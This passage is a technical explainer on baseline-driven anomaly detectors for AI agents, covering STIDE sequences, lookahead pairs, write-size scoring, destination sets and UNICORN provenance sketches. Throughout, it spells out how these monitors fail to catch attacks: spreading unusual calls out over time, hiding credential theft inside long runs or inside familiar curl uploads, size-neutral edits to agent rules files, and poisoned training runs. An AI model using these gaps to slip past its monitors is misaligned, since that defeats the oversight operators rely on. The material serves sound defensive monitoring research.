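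All repeats of a scenario must stay on the same side of the split, and they shouldn't count as independent evidence. If n runs consist of m repeats per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between repeats, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For 60 runs in sets of three, that gives 30 if ρ is 0.5 and only 20 if repeats always give the same result. Chen and colleagues avoid having to guess ρ. They estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random, keeping all three runs of each together.

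The collection should also include runs that change nothing. Of the team's 236 clean runs, 86 changed no self-state file, and dropping them would raise the mean from 0.99 changed files per run to 1.56. The effect would be worse for coding, where about 51 of the 60 runs changed nothing. With a baseline built from only the remaining nine or so, one change per run would look normal and a run with no changes would look anomalous.

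The mix matters in testing for the same reason. Of the 60 test runs, 32 changed self-state and 28 didn't. A detector that flags every change would have a false-positive rate of 100 percent on the runs that changed self-state, zero on the others and 53 percent overall. Reporting only one of these figures could make the detector look useless or perfect.

A clean run also has to be free of hidden attacks, which can be hard to establish. King and colleagues call a session benign only if they made no malicious change to its tools or inputs. They call a session latent if the agent used the poisoned tools or inputs but the attack's expected effect didn't appear, and dormant if the agent never used them. For scoring, they count most of these sessions as non-attacks.

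Their sensitivity test suggests that latent sessions are especially dangerous in a training set. When the team counted them as attacks, the area under the curve changed little (−0.045 to +0.010), which means the detectors scored them much like successful attacks. When the team also counted dormant sessions as attacks, the area fell by 0.081 to 0.179, as expected if dormant sessions look like ordinary work. A baseline trained on latent runs labelled as clean would therefore learn to accept some of the behavior it should flag. It is safest to leave out both kinds.

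Outside a laboratory, nobody has a list of the poisoned inputs. An operator can start each run from a known copy of the agent's memory and settings, use documents and tools that someone has reviewed, and compare the files before and after the run. A person should also check unusual runs and new network addresses before adding them to the baseline. If the detector keeps a list of known addresses, one bad run among 45 is enough to make it accept the attacker's address from then on. Automatically deleting every unusual run also removes rare but harmless behavior, which leads to false alarms later. A run can also be bad without an attack, as in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, where some agents broke a task rule.

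Clean and attack runs used for testing should come from the same setup, and Skynet's evaluation is weak on this point. For part of their study, Chen and colleagues made 21 matched pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same task, starting files, tools and model, and differed only in the malicious content, so a detector that separates them can't be relying on a difference between benchmarks.

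### The objection that agents have no stable normal

All of this assumes that agents have normal behavior that a monitor can learn. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, another ARMO post, rejects this assumption and calls behavioral baselines for agents a "category error". His argument concerns Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines in short-lived units called pods. If a monitor needs 24 hours to learn a pod's behavior and the pod lasts only four hours, the monitor never finishes learning. The agent's actions also change with every prompt, and each new model or tool changes what counts as normal. An attack on a new pod then appears among dozens of alerts about harmless actions that other new pods are taking for the first time.

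Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Agent System Operations* that existing monitoring techniques aren't sufficient for agents, because traditional software is largely deterministic, while agents depend on probabilistic models, memory and tools chosen as they work. The AgentCgroup measurements by Zheng and colleagues support part of this argument. One task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs, and the agent changed different files and used a different strategy each time. Across tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes.

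ARMO's product addresses the problem with pods by attaching the baseline to the Deployment, the Kubernetes object that specifies which containers to run and replaces pods as they disappear. The product can then compare a twelve-minute-old pod with weeks of history from earlier pods. Hirschberg says the failure of per-pod baselines is no reason to abandon behavioral profiles. ARMO is promoting its own product in both posts, so they are better evidence of how the design works than of how well it detects attacks.

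Variation between prompts is a more serious difficulty, but a baseline only needs a feature whose distribution stays reasonably steady, even if individual runs vary. Running time would be a poor choice for the task that took between 222 and 402 seconds. Early memory use was much steadier in the same study, averaging 183 megabytes with Haiku and 188 with GLM. Chen and colleagues' coding runs involved many different exercises, yet none changed more than one self-state file. Stability therefore depends on the feature and on the level at which the monitor measures it.

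Profiling by Deployment works well for an agent with one narrow job, such as answering support tickets, because the deployment and the workload are then nearly the same thing. It is much less helpful for a general assistant that both writes code and changes its own settings. All four of Chen and colleagues' workloads could run under one Deployment, and its profile would then be a pooled baseline. Profiling such an agent still requires a trustworthy label for the type of task, as well as new clean runs when the agent's model or software changes. The operator can collect some of these runs before release by running the new version on a fixed set of scenarios.

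## Learning normal from sequences of system calls

A monitor compares new runs with a description of clean runs that share a workload label. The oldest such description is the order in which programs make their calls. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded which calls followed which in clean traces and counted every new combination as a possible sign of intrusion. Researchers still use STIDE ("sequence time-delay embedding"), a successor to their program, as a point of comparison. Chen and colleagues ran it on their agents' core processes, with sequences of six calls and a separate baseline for each workload.

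### The sliding window

A trace lists the calls that one process makes, in order. STIDE uses only the names of the calls and ignores their arguments, results and timing. In training, it slides a window of k calls along each clean trace, one call at a time, and stores each distinct sequence it finds. To score a new trace, it slides the same window along it and gives each sequence a 0 if it is in the store and a 1 if it is not.

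Take k = 3 and a clean trace of seven calls: `openat`, `read`, `write`, `close`, `openat`, `read`, `close`. The window fits in five positions, and each gives a different sequence:

- `openat`, `read`, `write`
- `read`, `write`, `close`
- `write`, `close`, `openat`
- `close`, `openat`, `read`
- `openat`, `read`, `close`

Suppose a later process calls `openat`, `read`, `connect`, `write` and `close`. Its trace has three windows, and none of them is in the store.

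| Window in the new trace | A closest stored window | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| `openat`, `read`, `connect` | `openat`, `read`, `write` | 1 |
| `read`, `connect`, `write` | `read`, `write`, `close` | 2 |
| `connect`, `write`, `close` | `read`, `write`, `close` | 1 |

Only `connect` is new, but every window that contains it is unseen. In a longer trace, one new call normally produces k unseen windows in a row, so unseen windows tend to come in bursts.

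The last column is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two sequences differ. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) measured the distance from each window to its closest stored sequence, then divided the largest distance in the trace by k, which gives 2/3 here. STIDE uses the simpler yes-or-no test.

Suppose the process reads a file of cloud credentials instead of a project file, copies the contents to another file and closes it. Its calls are `openat`, `read`, `write` and `close`, and both windows are in the store. STIDE reports nothing unusual because the file's name is an argument, and STIDE ignores arguments. Forrest and colleagues left them out to see how well the simplest definition of normal would work.

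An agent's run contains many processes, and the window has to follow each one separately because mixing their calls into one trace would create sequences that depend on the scheduler's timing. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, give a new process a copy of its parent's current window and empty the window at `execve`, when a different program takes over. They fill the empty positions with a placeholder so that checking can start at the first call. An earlier monitor, pH, also switched to the new program's own baseline at `execve`. Separate baselines would be sensible for agents too, since a single store for all programs would accept sequences from Python that it had learned only from `git`.

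The store also depends on the recorder. In a log with only 15 kinds of call, like the one King and colleagues collected, two calls can appear next to each other even though other calls came between them on the machine. A baseline from that log is useless for a recorder that captures every call. For the same reason, if the recorder loses one event, up to k − 1 windows span the gap and may look new.

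### Lookahead pairs and full sequences

STIDE stores full sequences, whereas the 1996 method stored lookahead pairs, each recording that one call followed another at a given distance. With a window of three, the distances are one and two. The clean trace above gives ten distinct pairs, such as "`read` directly after `openat`" and "`write` two calls after `openat`".

A trace of L calls contains

(k − 1)(L − k/2)

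pairs to check. For the five-call trace with `connect`, that makes 2 × (5 − 1.5) = 7, and five of the seven are unseen.

Lookahead pairs accept more than full sequences do. Suppose the clean traces contain these three windows:

- `read`, `connect`, `close`
- `read`, `write`, `sendto`
- `socket`, `connect`, `sendto`

A new process then calls `read`, `connect`, `sendto`. The full sequence has not appeared before, so STIDE flags it. But each pair in it has appeared before: `connect` directly after `read`, `sendto` directly after `connect`, and `sendto` two calls after `read`. The lookahead method therefore accepts the sequence, which could be a harmless variation or a theft.

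Inoue and Somayaji measured how much this leniency reduces false alarms, using traces from `named`, a server that looks up internet addresses. They trained on 21 days of calls and tested on 12. At k = 6, the lookahead method produced 3 false anomalies in the test period, while full sequences produced 106, or about 9 a day. The lookahead method produced fewer because its pairs allowed about 9.4 million sequences, whereas the full-sequence store accepted 958.

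The advantage was much smaller on the printing data, which came from many different machines and had the smallest training set. Inoue and Somayaji didn't run a new comparison of how many attacks each method catches, relying instead on earlier experiments that found similar detection for windows of 6 to 10 calls. They acknowledged that lookahead pairs are easier to evade. Their results are strong evidence about false alarms on a steady server, but how many more attacks lookahead pairs would miss remains uncertain.

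### The experiments on sendmail and lpr

Forrest and colleagues tested their method on sendmail, which delivers mail, and lpr, which prints documents. Both programs ran with administrator privileges, so an intruder who exploited a flaw in one could take over the machine. The team sent 112 artificial messages through sendmail to exercise features such as forwarding, queuing and bounced mail. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs at k = 6. In a sample of 10,000 calls, almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000.

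The team then compared other programs with sendmail's baseline and found that between about 5 and 32 percent of their pairs were absent from it. Attacks on sendmail itself caused smaller deviations, because most of the program's work continued as usual. The table shows these results alongside those from 1998, when Hofmeyr and colleagues switched to full sequences of ten calls.

| Trace | Unseen pairs, Forrest and colleagues, k = 6 | Unseen windows, Hofmeyr and colleagues, k = 10 |
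|---|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail append text to a protected file | 4.1% | 25% |
| Attack that overflows a buffer in sendmail through the system log | 1.5–4.2% | 17–30% |
| "Decode" attack, which overwrites a file through an old mail alias | 0.3% | 1–2% |
| Attack that replaces a file through lpr's print queue | 1.4% | 9% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% | 22% and 33% |
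| Mail-forwarding loop, a fault without an attacker | 1.8% | 10–18% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one new call causes mismatches in a larger share of the windows than of the pairs. The ranking within each column is more informative. The decode attack produces the weakest signal in both columns, and a forwarding loop can disturb the trace more than a real attack does.

The sendmail results contain no estimate of false alarms. The team kept adding unseen combinations from clean messages to the baseline until none remained, so the clean messages scored zero by design. Hofmeyr and colleagues did estimate the false alarm rate for real use of lpr. They recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at MIT over two weeks, trained on up to 700 randomly chosen jobs and tested on the rest. They got about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training set to 1,400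 jobs halved that rate. They had set the threshold just low enough to catch the only lpr attack they had, so catching a second attack might have required a lower threshold, which could have raised more false alarms.

Some of the alarms on clean jobs pointed to real problems, such as a full disk or a missing printer socket. An operator might want to know about these even though nobody had attacked the machine.

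The same team also recorded lpr at the University of New Mexico. Only 29 percent of the distinct sequences from MIT also occurred there, even though the program and operating system were the same. Both baselines still detected the lpr attack almost identically. Somebody else's baseline may therefore detect an attack but also raise many false alarms, so operators need clean runs from their own machines.

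These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They covered a few attacks on 1990s Unix programs that each did one job. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because a program's code makes its calls in fixed places, while an exploit either injects new code or pushes the program into a branch it rarely uses. A misled agent usually needs neither, because it can run `cat` or `curl` along their ordinary code paths. The team predicted that the method would miss an intruder using another person's account, and an agent following an attacker's instructions is a similar case.

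### Why six calls?

Hofmeyr and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 30 calls. Above six, the length made little difference to the strength of the signal, but below six the decode attack went undetected. They recommended six or slightly more and used ten to leave a margin for error. Other researchers adopted six without knowing why it worked.

In 2001, Lee and Xiang suggested that the right window length depends on conditional entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next call from the calls before it. In the sendmail data, conditional entropy fell almost to zero once sequences reached six or seven calls, so a window of that length would contain nearly everything useful for predicting the next call.

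A year later, Tan and Maxion found a simpler explanation in *Why 6?*. They looked for minimal foreign sequences, which never occur in the clean data even though all their shorter parts do. In the earlier toy trace, `read`, `close`, `openat` is one of these. The clean trace contains `read`, `close` and also `close`, `openat`, but never all three calls in that order, so detecting the sequence requires a window of at least three calls.

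One process in a decode trace contained the following sequence, and no shorter part of it was new:

`fork`, `connect`, `close`, `close`, `connect`, `open`.

This is why the attack was detectable only at k = 6 and above. Tan and Maxion list ten other traces from the same sendmail collection, each containing an unseen pair of calls, so a window of two would have detected them. If the New Mexico team had left out that one decode trace, the well-known window length might have been two instead of six.

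Tan and Maxion confirmed the rule with artificial data. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of 2 to 9 symbols into a regular stream and tested window lengths of 2 to 15. STIDE detected a sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. A second detector, which used the probability of each symbol given those before it, detected all of them because the inserted sequences consisted of rare parts. STIDE ignores frequency, so it treats a part that occurred once in a million calls the same as a common one.

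The entropy explanation did poorly in their tests. Random data with 53 symbols showed the same drop at six. In a limited sample, most long sequences occur only once, so the next symbol appears perfectly predictable even when it is random.

A designer therefore can't find the best window length from clean data alone, because it depends on attacks the designer hasn't seen. In the measurements from `named`, longer windows produced more false alarms. Full sequences gave 106 false anomalies at k = 6, 400 at k = 10 and 17,920 at k = 32. For false alarms, this contradicts Tan and Maxion's claim that a window longer than necessary takes more computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Inoue and Somayaji reduced false alarms by checking only some positions in a long window. With eight randomly chosen positions out of 32, false alarms from full sequences fell from about 1,534 a day to 8.5.

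Tan and Maxion also point out that nobody had shown that the six-call sequence in the decode trace came from the attack. It could have been harmless behavior missing from the training data. Either way, there is no special reason to think that a sequence length of six suits an agent's processes.

### Other sequence models

A stored list of sequences is a crude model, so researchers soon tried to improve on it. In 1999, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter compared STIDE with three alternatives. One also used the frequency of sequences, another learned rules from the traces, and the third was a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as moving between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call. The alternatives took more computation, but Inoue and Somayaji report that none was significantly more accurate than STIDE.

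*The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, a 2008 review of the field by Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, concludes from that comparison that the choice of data set affected the results much more than the choice of model. An improvement on one program's traces is therefore weak evidence that a model will do better on another's, and agents differ from sendmail more than most programs do.

Later gains came mainly from giving the detector more information. Sekar and colleagues added the program counter, which shows where in the program's code a call came from. Their model learned the allowed moves from one location to the next. According to the review by Forrest and colleagues, it had fewer false alarms and settled on a stable baseline about ten times faster than a model of call sequences. Other teams derived the allowed sequences from the program's code. This eliminates false alarms about legal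 behavior, but the detector also accepts dangerous branches that the program never normally uses. Tandon and Chan reported better detection when they combined rules for the calls' arguments with rules for sequences, although their system ran 4 to 10 times more slowly.

For an agent, code locations are probably less useful than arguments, because code locations can reveal that an attacker has hijacked `cat`, but not that the agent has used `cat` normally to read the wrong file.

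Later detectors used neural networks such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads calls in order and learns to predict the next one. A detector can then flag a trace whose calls the network rates as improbable. An LSTM can use a longer history than a six-call window and, unlike STIDE, can distinguish common continuations from rare ones. King and colleagues tried an LSTM on the raw calls from their agent sessions. They also tried BERT-MIL, which combines evidence from many pieces of a trace, and variants of the Set Transformer, a network designed for unordered collections. All underperformed, so the team concentrated on other detectors, including some that used counts and ratios of calls.

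Sequence models performed poorly on agents in this comparison, but the result isn't conclusive. The collection is small for training a large network from scratch, and each label applies to a whole session. If an attack occupies only a few dozen of the session's events, the network has to learn which ones mattered. The comparison also didn't include STIDE. Still, the result suggests that a more powerful model of call order does not make up for the missing arguments.

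### Why long runs break the simplest rule

The simplest way to turn STIDE's scores into a decision is to flag a run if it contains any unseen window. This fails on long runs. If a clean run has n windows and each has an independent chance r of being new, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose a baseline recognizes 99.9 percent of the windows in clean runs. The average session that King and colleagues recorded has about 3,500 events and nearly as many windows. The chance of at least one false alarm in a clean session of that length is then 1 − 0.999³⁵⁰⁰, or about 97 percent.

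| Share of clean windows that are new | Run of 350 windows | Run of 3,500 windows | Run of 35,000 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.4% | 30% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.35% | 3.4% | 30% |

Keeping false alarms to 1 percent of runs with 3,500 windows requires that at most about one window in 350,000 be new. On `named`, about one full sequence in 28,000 at k = 6 was still unseen after training on more than six million calls. That rate would cause false alarms in about 12 percent of runs of this length. The lookahead method's rate was about one in a million, which would cause them in about 0.35 percent. Either method would probably raise more false alarms on an agent, because an agent runs many programs and its tasks vary.

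The assumption of independence makes these figures too high. With k = 6, one new call creates six unseen windows together. In the example with a rate of one in 1,000, a run has 3.5 unseen windows on average. If they always come in groups of six, a run has 0.58 groups on average, and the chance of at least one group falls from 97 to about 44 percent. This is still far too many false alarms. The exact figure depends on how the new behavior is spread across runs.

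Dividing the number of unseen windows by the length of the run doesn't solve the problem. Thirty unseen windows make up 30 percent of a run with 100 windows but less than 1 percent of one with 3,500. An attacker could hide a short theft in a long task because the windows from harmless work would lower the percentage.

### Estimating how much is still missing

The designer can estimate r from the clean runs before testing the detector. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed, is

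r ≈ N₁ / N,

where N₁ is the number of distinct windows that occurred exactly once and N is the total number of windows, including repeats. The reasoning is simple. If we remove one window from the data, it is new to the remaining data only if it occurred nowhere else. The share of windows that occurred once therefore estimates the chance that the next window will be new.

If 45 clean coding runs have 3,500 windows each, or 157,500 in total, and 158 distinct windows occurred exactly once, the estimate is about one in 1,000, and the simplest rule will fail. In the toy trace, all five windows occurred once, so the estimate is 100 percent, which shows that seven calls are too few for a reliable baseline.

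The estimate can be much too low for agents because windows from the same run aren't independent. Suppose one run uses an unusual archive tool that repeats the same new sequence 40 times. No other run contains this sequence, but it doesn't count toward N₁ because it occurred more than once. A future run with another unusual tool would produce new sequences that the estimate didn't account for.

It is better to leave out one run at a time and count the windows in it that appear in no other run. If f₁ distinct windows appear in exactly one of m runs, the next run should contain about f₁/m new ones. With 45 runs and 90 such windows, that is two per run on average. The designer should leave out all repeats of a scenario together, as in the split between training and test runs.

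These estimates also show whether more clean runs would help. At MIT, the store of lpr sequences grew quickly at first but very little after about 1,000 print jobs. If an agent's f₁/m is still high after many runs, the workload may be too varied for full sequences, and the designer could try a shorter window or lookahead pairs.

### Counting unseen windows within a stretch

Since some unseen windows are inevitable, STIDE can require several of them close together before raising an alarm. The stretch over which it counts is the locality frame. In Tan and Maxion's example, the frame covers the latest 20 windows. If u(t) is 1 when window t is unseen and 0 otherwise, the count is

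c(t) = u(t) + u(t − 1) + … + u(t − 19).

The monitor raises an alarm when c(t) reaches a threshold. To judge a whole run, it can use the highest count from any of the run's processes. Unlike a percentage of the full trace, this count isn't diluted by thousands of ordinary calls before or after an attack.

The frame would be very effective if unseen windows were independent. If one window in 1,000 were unseen, a run of 3,500 windows would have a less than 0.5 percent chance of containing three or more unseen windows within any frame, compared with a 97 percent chance of containing at least one overall. In practice, unseen windows come in bursts, so the improvement is smaller. With k = 6, one new harmless call can produce six unseen windows in a row, enough to cross a threshold of three. A threshold of seven would ignore that call if there were no other new calls nearby.

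A higher threshold also misses more attacks. The decode process, which made a window length of six well known, has only one unseen window at k = 6, so any threshold above one would miss it. An attacker who knows about the frame can also spread unusual calls out over time. And the frame can't help if the window is too short to detect the sequence, because it only counts mismatches that STIDE has found.

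The pH monitor, a modification of the Linux kernel, slowed a process down based on its recent anomalies instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. An isolated anomaly caused a delay too short for a user to notice, but clusters of anomalies caused exponentially longer delays. Real attacks tended to trigger delays of hours, long enough for many network connections to time out. Scaling the delay this way reduces the harm from an occasional false alarm, but a coding agent that makes a cluster of harmless new calls could still stall in the middle of a build.

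Agents pose another difficulty because they often start many short processes. A command that makes only 12 calls has seven windows at k = 6, so it cannot fill a frame of 20. If an attack uses ten such commands, with two unseen windows in each, the highest count in any process is two, even though the run contains 20 unseen windows. A second count across all the run's processes, in time order, would catch this pattern, but it would also add together harmless new calls from programs running at the same time. The designer needs to try both counts on clean runs that weren't used for training, including some as long as the longest expected in practice, because a longer run has more chances to reach any threshold.

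## Learning normal from files, connections and processes

STIDE can miss the theft of a credentials file because it ignores each call's arguments and results. These show which file a process changed and by how much, where it connected, how many bytes it sent and which program it started. A baseline can learn from these details instead. But while Linux has only a few hundred system calls, an agent can encounter any number of file names, addresses and programs, so the designer has to choose which differences to keep.

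### Scoring a write by size and timing

Chen and colleagues built a detector that takes two measurements of each write to an agent's self-state. The first, δ, is the change in the file's size in bytes, which is negative if the file shrank. The second is the time since the last write with the same key, meaning the same file and type of operation. The detector compares both measurements with those of clean writes that have the same key.

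If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean writes for that key, with s for size and t for time, the score is

max( |δ − μₛ| / σₛ , |q − μₜ| / σₜ ),

where q is the logarithm of the time gap, or of one millisecond if the gap is shorter. The detector flags a run if any of its writes scores 2 or more. One large deviation is enough, but two moderate ones don't add up, so a write that is 1.5 standard deviations off on both measurements passes.

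Because of the logarithm, a gap half the usual length counts as much as one twice the usual length. Suppose clean writes to the memory file typically come 60 seconds apart, and one standard deviation on the log scale corresponds to a factor of 2.7. The detector then flags gaps shorter than about 8 seconds or longer than about 7 minutes.

Small samples need extra rules. If three clean writes each add 40 bytes, their standard deviation is zero, and a write of 41 bytes would be infinitely unusual. Chen and colleagues therefore never let σₛ fall below 10 percent of the average size change or one byte. Here σₛ becomes 4 bytes, so a write has to differ from 40 by at least 8 bytes to raise an alarm. If all the clean time gaps are identical, a matching gap scores 0 and any other gap scores 5. A combination of file and operation that never occurred in training gets an infinite score.

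The detector omits the timing part if it has no earlier write to measure from. This probably happens often, because the median clean run in the study contained only one self-state write and none contained more than four. The detector must therefore rely mostly on size.

The threshold of 2 is fairly strict. If clean measurements followed a normal curve, about 4.6 percent would lie at least 2 standard deviations from the mean. A run with one write has one chance to raise a false alarm, while a run with four writes to the same file has seven, from four sizes and three gaps. If those seven were independent, about 28 percent of such runs would raise at least one false alarm. Real write sizes are often lopsided, which can hide a malicious write. Nine clean writes of 20 bytes and one of 2,000 have a mean of 218 and a standard deviation of 626, so a malicious write of 1,000 bytes scores only 1.2,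 below the threshold.

The score also ignores the file's contents. Changing `tests: required` to `tests: optional` doesn't change the file's size, so the edit looks normal in any file whose clean edits include small corrections. Chen and colleagues include edits of at most four bytes in their catalogue of attacks for a similar reason. Deleting a file or changing its permissions involves no write, so the detector has nothing to score.

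### The same write in two workloads

An invented example shows what separate baselines change. Suppose writes to one file add 20 bytes on average in coding runs, with a standard deviation of 10, and 400 bytes in operations runs, with a standard deviation of 150. If each workload supplies half of the clean writes, the pooled mean is 210. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances plus the squared distance of each workload's mean from the pooled mean:

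(10² + 150²) / 2 + 190² = 11,300 + 36,100 = 47,400.

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 218. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from the gap between the two workloads, and the rest comes from variation within them. Suppose an attack adds 300 bytes.

| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of a 300-byte write | Size changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
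| Pooled | 210 | 218 | 0.4 | −225 to 645 |
| Coding | 20 | 10 | 28 | 0 to 40 |
| Operations | 400 | 150 | 0.7 | 100 to 700 |

In a coding run, the 300-byte attack write scores well below the threshold against the pooled baseline but far above it against the coding baseline. Separate baselines can also prevent false alarms. A harmless 680-byte write in an operations run scores 2.2 against the pooled baseline but only 1.9 against the operations baseline. However, the same 300-byte attack in an operations run passes with either of these baselines.

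### Borrowing from the pooled baseline

The coding baseline in this example would be less convincing if it came from only a few writes. By the earlier estimate, the 45 coding runs that Chen and colleagues used for training contained only about seven changes to self-state files. Shrinkage addresses this by pulling a small workload's mean toward the pooled mean:

(n × workload mean + m × pooled mean) / (n + m).

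Here n is the number of clean writes from the workload, and m is the number of writes the pooled mean counts as. As n grows, the workload's own data outweighs the pooled mean. A standard deviation from seven values is also unreliable, so the table applies the same weights to the variances.

| Coding writes, n | Weight of the pooled data, m | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of a 300-byte write |
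|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 28 |
| 7 | 1 | 44 | 78 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 115 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 7 | 37 | 66 | 4.0 |

With seven writes and m = 7, the attack passes, so too much shrinkage brings back the original problem. A standard rule sets m to the average variance within workloads divided by the variance between their means. Here that is 11,300 / 36,100, or about 0.3, so the estimate for each workload should rely very little on data from the others. Shrinking the variance toward the within-workload average of 11,300 would also be better than shrinking it toward the pooled 47,400, which includes the variance between the means. With n = 7 and m = 1, this change raises the attack's score from 3.3 to 6.6.

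If coding runs have never touched a file, n is zero and the formula returns the pooled mean. The score is no longer infinite, which avoids an alarm on every harmless first edit, but it also stops reflecting how unusual it is for a coding run to change that file. A designer could keep this information by using one score for how often a workload touches each file and another for the size of the edits.

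Chen and colleagues tested only fully pooled and fully separate baselines, so nobody knows from their study whether shrinkage would improve detection on agents.

### New destinations and new programs

Names such as network addresses can't be averaged, so the usual baseline is the set of all names that appeared in clean runs. For network connections, a new run's score is the number of distinct destinations it contacts that no clean run of the same workload contacted. The same rule works for programs, or for pairs of a program and the parent that started it.

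These sets work well for a narrow workload such as summarising documents. They are much less useful when the agent installs packages, as four invented coding runs illustrate.

| Clean coding run | Destinations it adds | Programs it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes `parser.py` without installing anything | model provider | shell, Python, `git` |
| Installs a package written in Python | name server, package index, download server | `pip` |
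| Installs a package that includes C code | another address for the download server | C compiler, assembler, linker |
| Builds a command-line tool from source | code-hosting site | `curl`, `tar`, `make`, the new tool |

The set of destinations grows because packages come from different places, and a large download service may use many addresses. The set of programs grows because an installation can compile code, run the package's own scripts and create programs that didn't exist before. Both sets will probably keep growing, since the next package can add to both. Leaving out one run at a time and counting what is new, as described in the previous section, would reveal this before deployment.

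With the larger sets, more attacks also look normal. After these four runs, K includes a site where anyone can store files, and the program set includes `curl`, which can send a file to any address, so stealing a file by uploading it to that site with `curl` adds nothing to either set. Recording each program's parent process helps somewhat, because it distinguishes `curl` started by an installer from `curl` started by the agent's shell. But an agent starts most of its commands through a shell, so the immediate parent often doesn't distinguish them. Longer chains of ancestors are more specific, but there are far more of them to learn.

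Another option is to describe the members more coarsely. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents ANCHOR, a system that finds suspicious activity in provenance graphs and has a language model investigate it. Its baseline of process connections reduces each address to "internal" or "external", because exact addresses are too sparse to learn from. This would stop alarms about each new package server, but once a program has made one external connection, the baseline can't distinguish a package server from an attacker's. Domain names would give more detail than "external" and be less sparse than exact addresses, but the `connect` call contains only an address, so the monitor would have to match it with an earlier name look-up.

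The ANCHOR team used a list of high-risk file actions instead of a baseline of which processes use which files, because paths vary too much and many are temporary. This part of the system therefore depends on attacks that somebody has already described. Chen and colleagues had an easier task because an agent's self-state consists of a few known files.

Simple membership has the further weakness that one appearance counts as much as a thousand. ANCHOR also computes a rarity score,

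log( N / max(d, 1) ),

where N is the number of clean time windows and d is the number in which a given entity played a given role, such as the target of a connection. If we count runs instead of windows and have 45 of them, a destination in every run scores 0, while one in a single run scores 3.8. A destination that never appeared also scores 3.8. One poisoned training run would therefore not make the attacker's address look familiar, as it would with a plain set. A package server that appeared once would look just as rare, however. ANCHOR uses rarity to link windows that already contain suspicious events, which limits the false alarms this could cause.

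The amount of data sent to each destination can help reveal an anomaly even when the destination is familiar. Installing a package involves small requests and large downloads, so a large upload to a package server would be unusual. A designer could score the logarithm of the bytes sent in the same way as the time gaps above. Small secrets, such as the 412 bytes of credentials in the sample trace from King and colleagues, would still get through because they easily fit in an ordinary request. An agent also regularly sends file contents to its model provider, so volume is a poor guide to theft through that connection.

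### How UNICORN compares provenance graphs

A provenance graph can show where the data came from, which a set of destinations or a count of bytes cannot. Its edges follow the flow of information, so a read leads from a file to a process and a write leads from a process to a file. *UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector designed for long, slow intrusions into servers. The detector summarises the whole graph and compares it with graphs from clean operation.

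UNICORN first describes each node by its neighborhood. A node starts with a plain label such as "file" or "process". UNICORN then adds to the label the incoming edges and the labels of the nodes they come from, in time order, and repeats this to reach further back. If one program downloads an archive, and a script reads the archive and writes to the agent's memory file, then after enough repetitions the memory file's label includes the script, the archive and the program that downloaded it.

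| Steps back from the memory file | What its label describes |
|---|---|
| 0 | a file |
| 1 | a file that a process wrote |
| 2 | a file that a process wrote after reading another file |
| 3 | the same, where a second process had written that other file |

The network connection that supplied the archive is four steps away. Han and colleagues normally used three, so the memory file's label would omit the connection. The labels also need enough detail about each node. If every file is labelled only "file", reading credentials before making a connection looks the same as reading settings. Chen and colleagues gave UNICORN graphs that recorded each node's role.

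An agent's main process is hard to describe this way. It receives every decision from a language model over the network and reads many files, so everything it writes has a long history. The labels are probably more informative for the short-lived programs it starts.

UNICORN next counts how many nodes have each label. It stores these counts in a histogram and gradually reduces the weight of older entries, so that the histogram reflects what the machine is doing now. An old event can still affect the histogram if it is part of a recent node's label. In tests on a build server, reducing the weight slowly worked well, while not reducing it at all or reducing it almost immediately gave poor results.

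To compare two histograms, UNICORN converts each label's count to a share of its graph's total. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each label and divides by the sum of the larger shares. Suppose four labels make up 50, 30, 20 and 0 percent of one graph and 50, 10, 20 and 20 percent of another. The smaller shares add up to 80 percent and the larger ones to 120, so the similarity is 0.67.

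New labels keep appearing as the graph grows, which makes the full histogram awkward to store and compare. UNICORN therefore reduces it to a sketch, a fixed-length list, usually of 2,000 entries. A special hashing method selects the entries so that the proportion that match between two sketches approximates the similarity of their histograms. In the example, about 1,333 of the 2,000 entries should match.

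During training, UNICORN makes a new sketch at regular intervals and groups similar sketches into clusters. On a server, the clusters might correspond to starting up, loading services and handling requests. UNICORN also records the order in which each clean run moved through its clusters. In use, it raises an alarm if a new sketch fits neither the current cluster nor a permitted next one in any of the recorded runs. The cause can be a state that never occurred in training or a familiar state at the wrong time. For example, a coding run that started with a package installation might be anomalous if clean runs always read project files first.

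The model doesn't change after training, so an intruder can't gradually teach it to accept an attack. But harmless new behavior keeps causing alarms until an operator retrains the model.

### What the UNICORN experiments support

One older collection of browsing and download tasks provides strong evidence for looking several steps back. UNICORN raised false alarms on 96 of its 125 clean test graphs when labels covered one step, but on only two when they covered three. Both were from the download task, which had the most varied activity.

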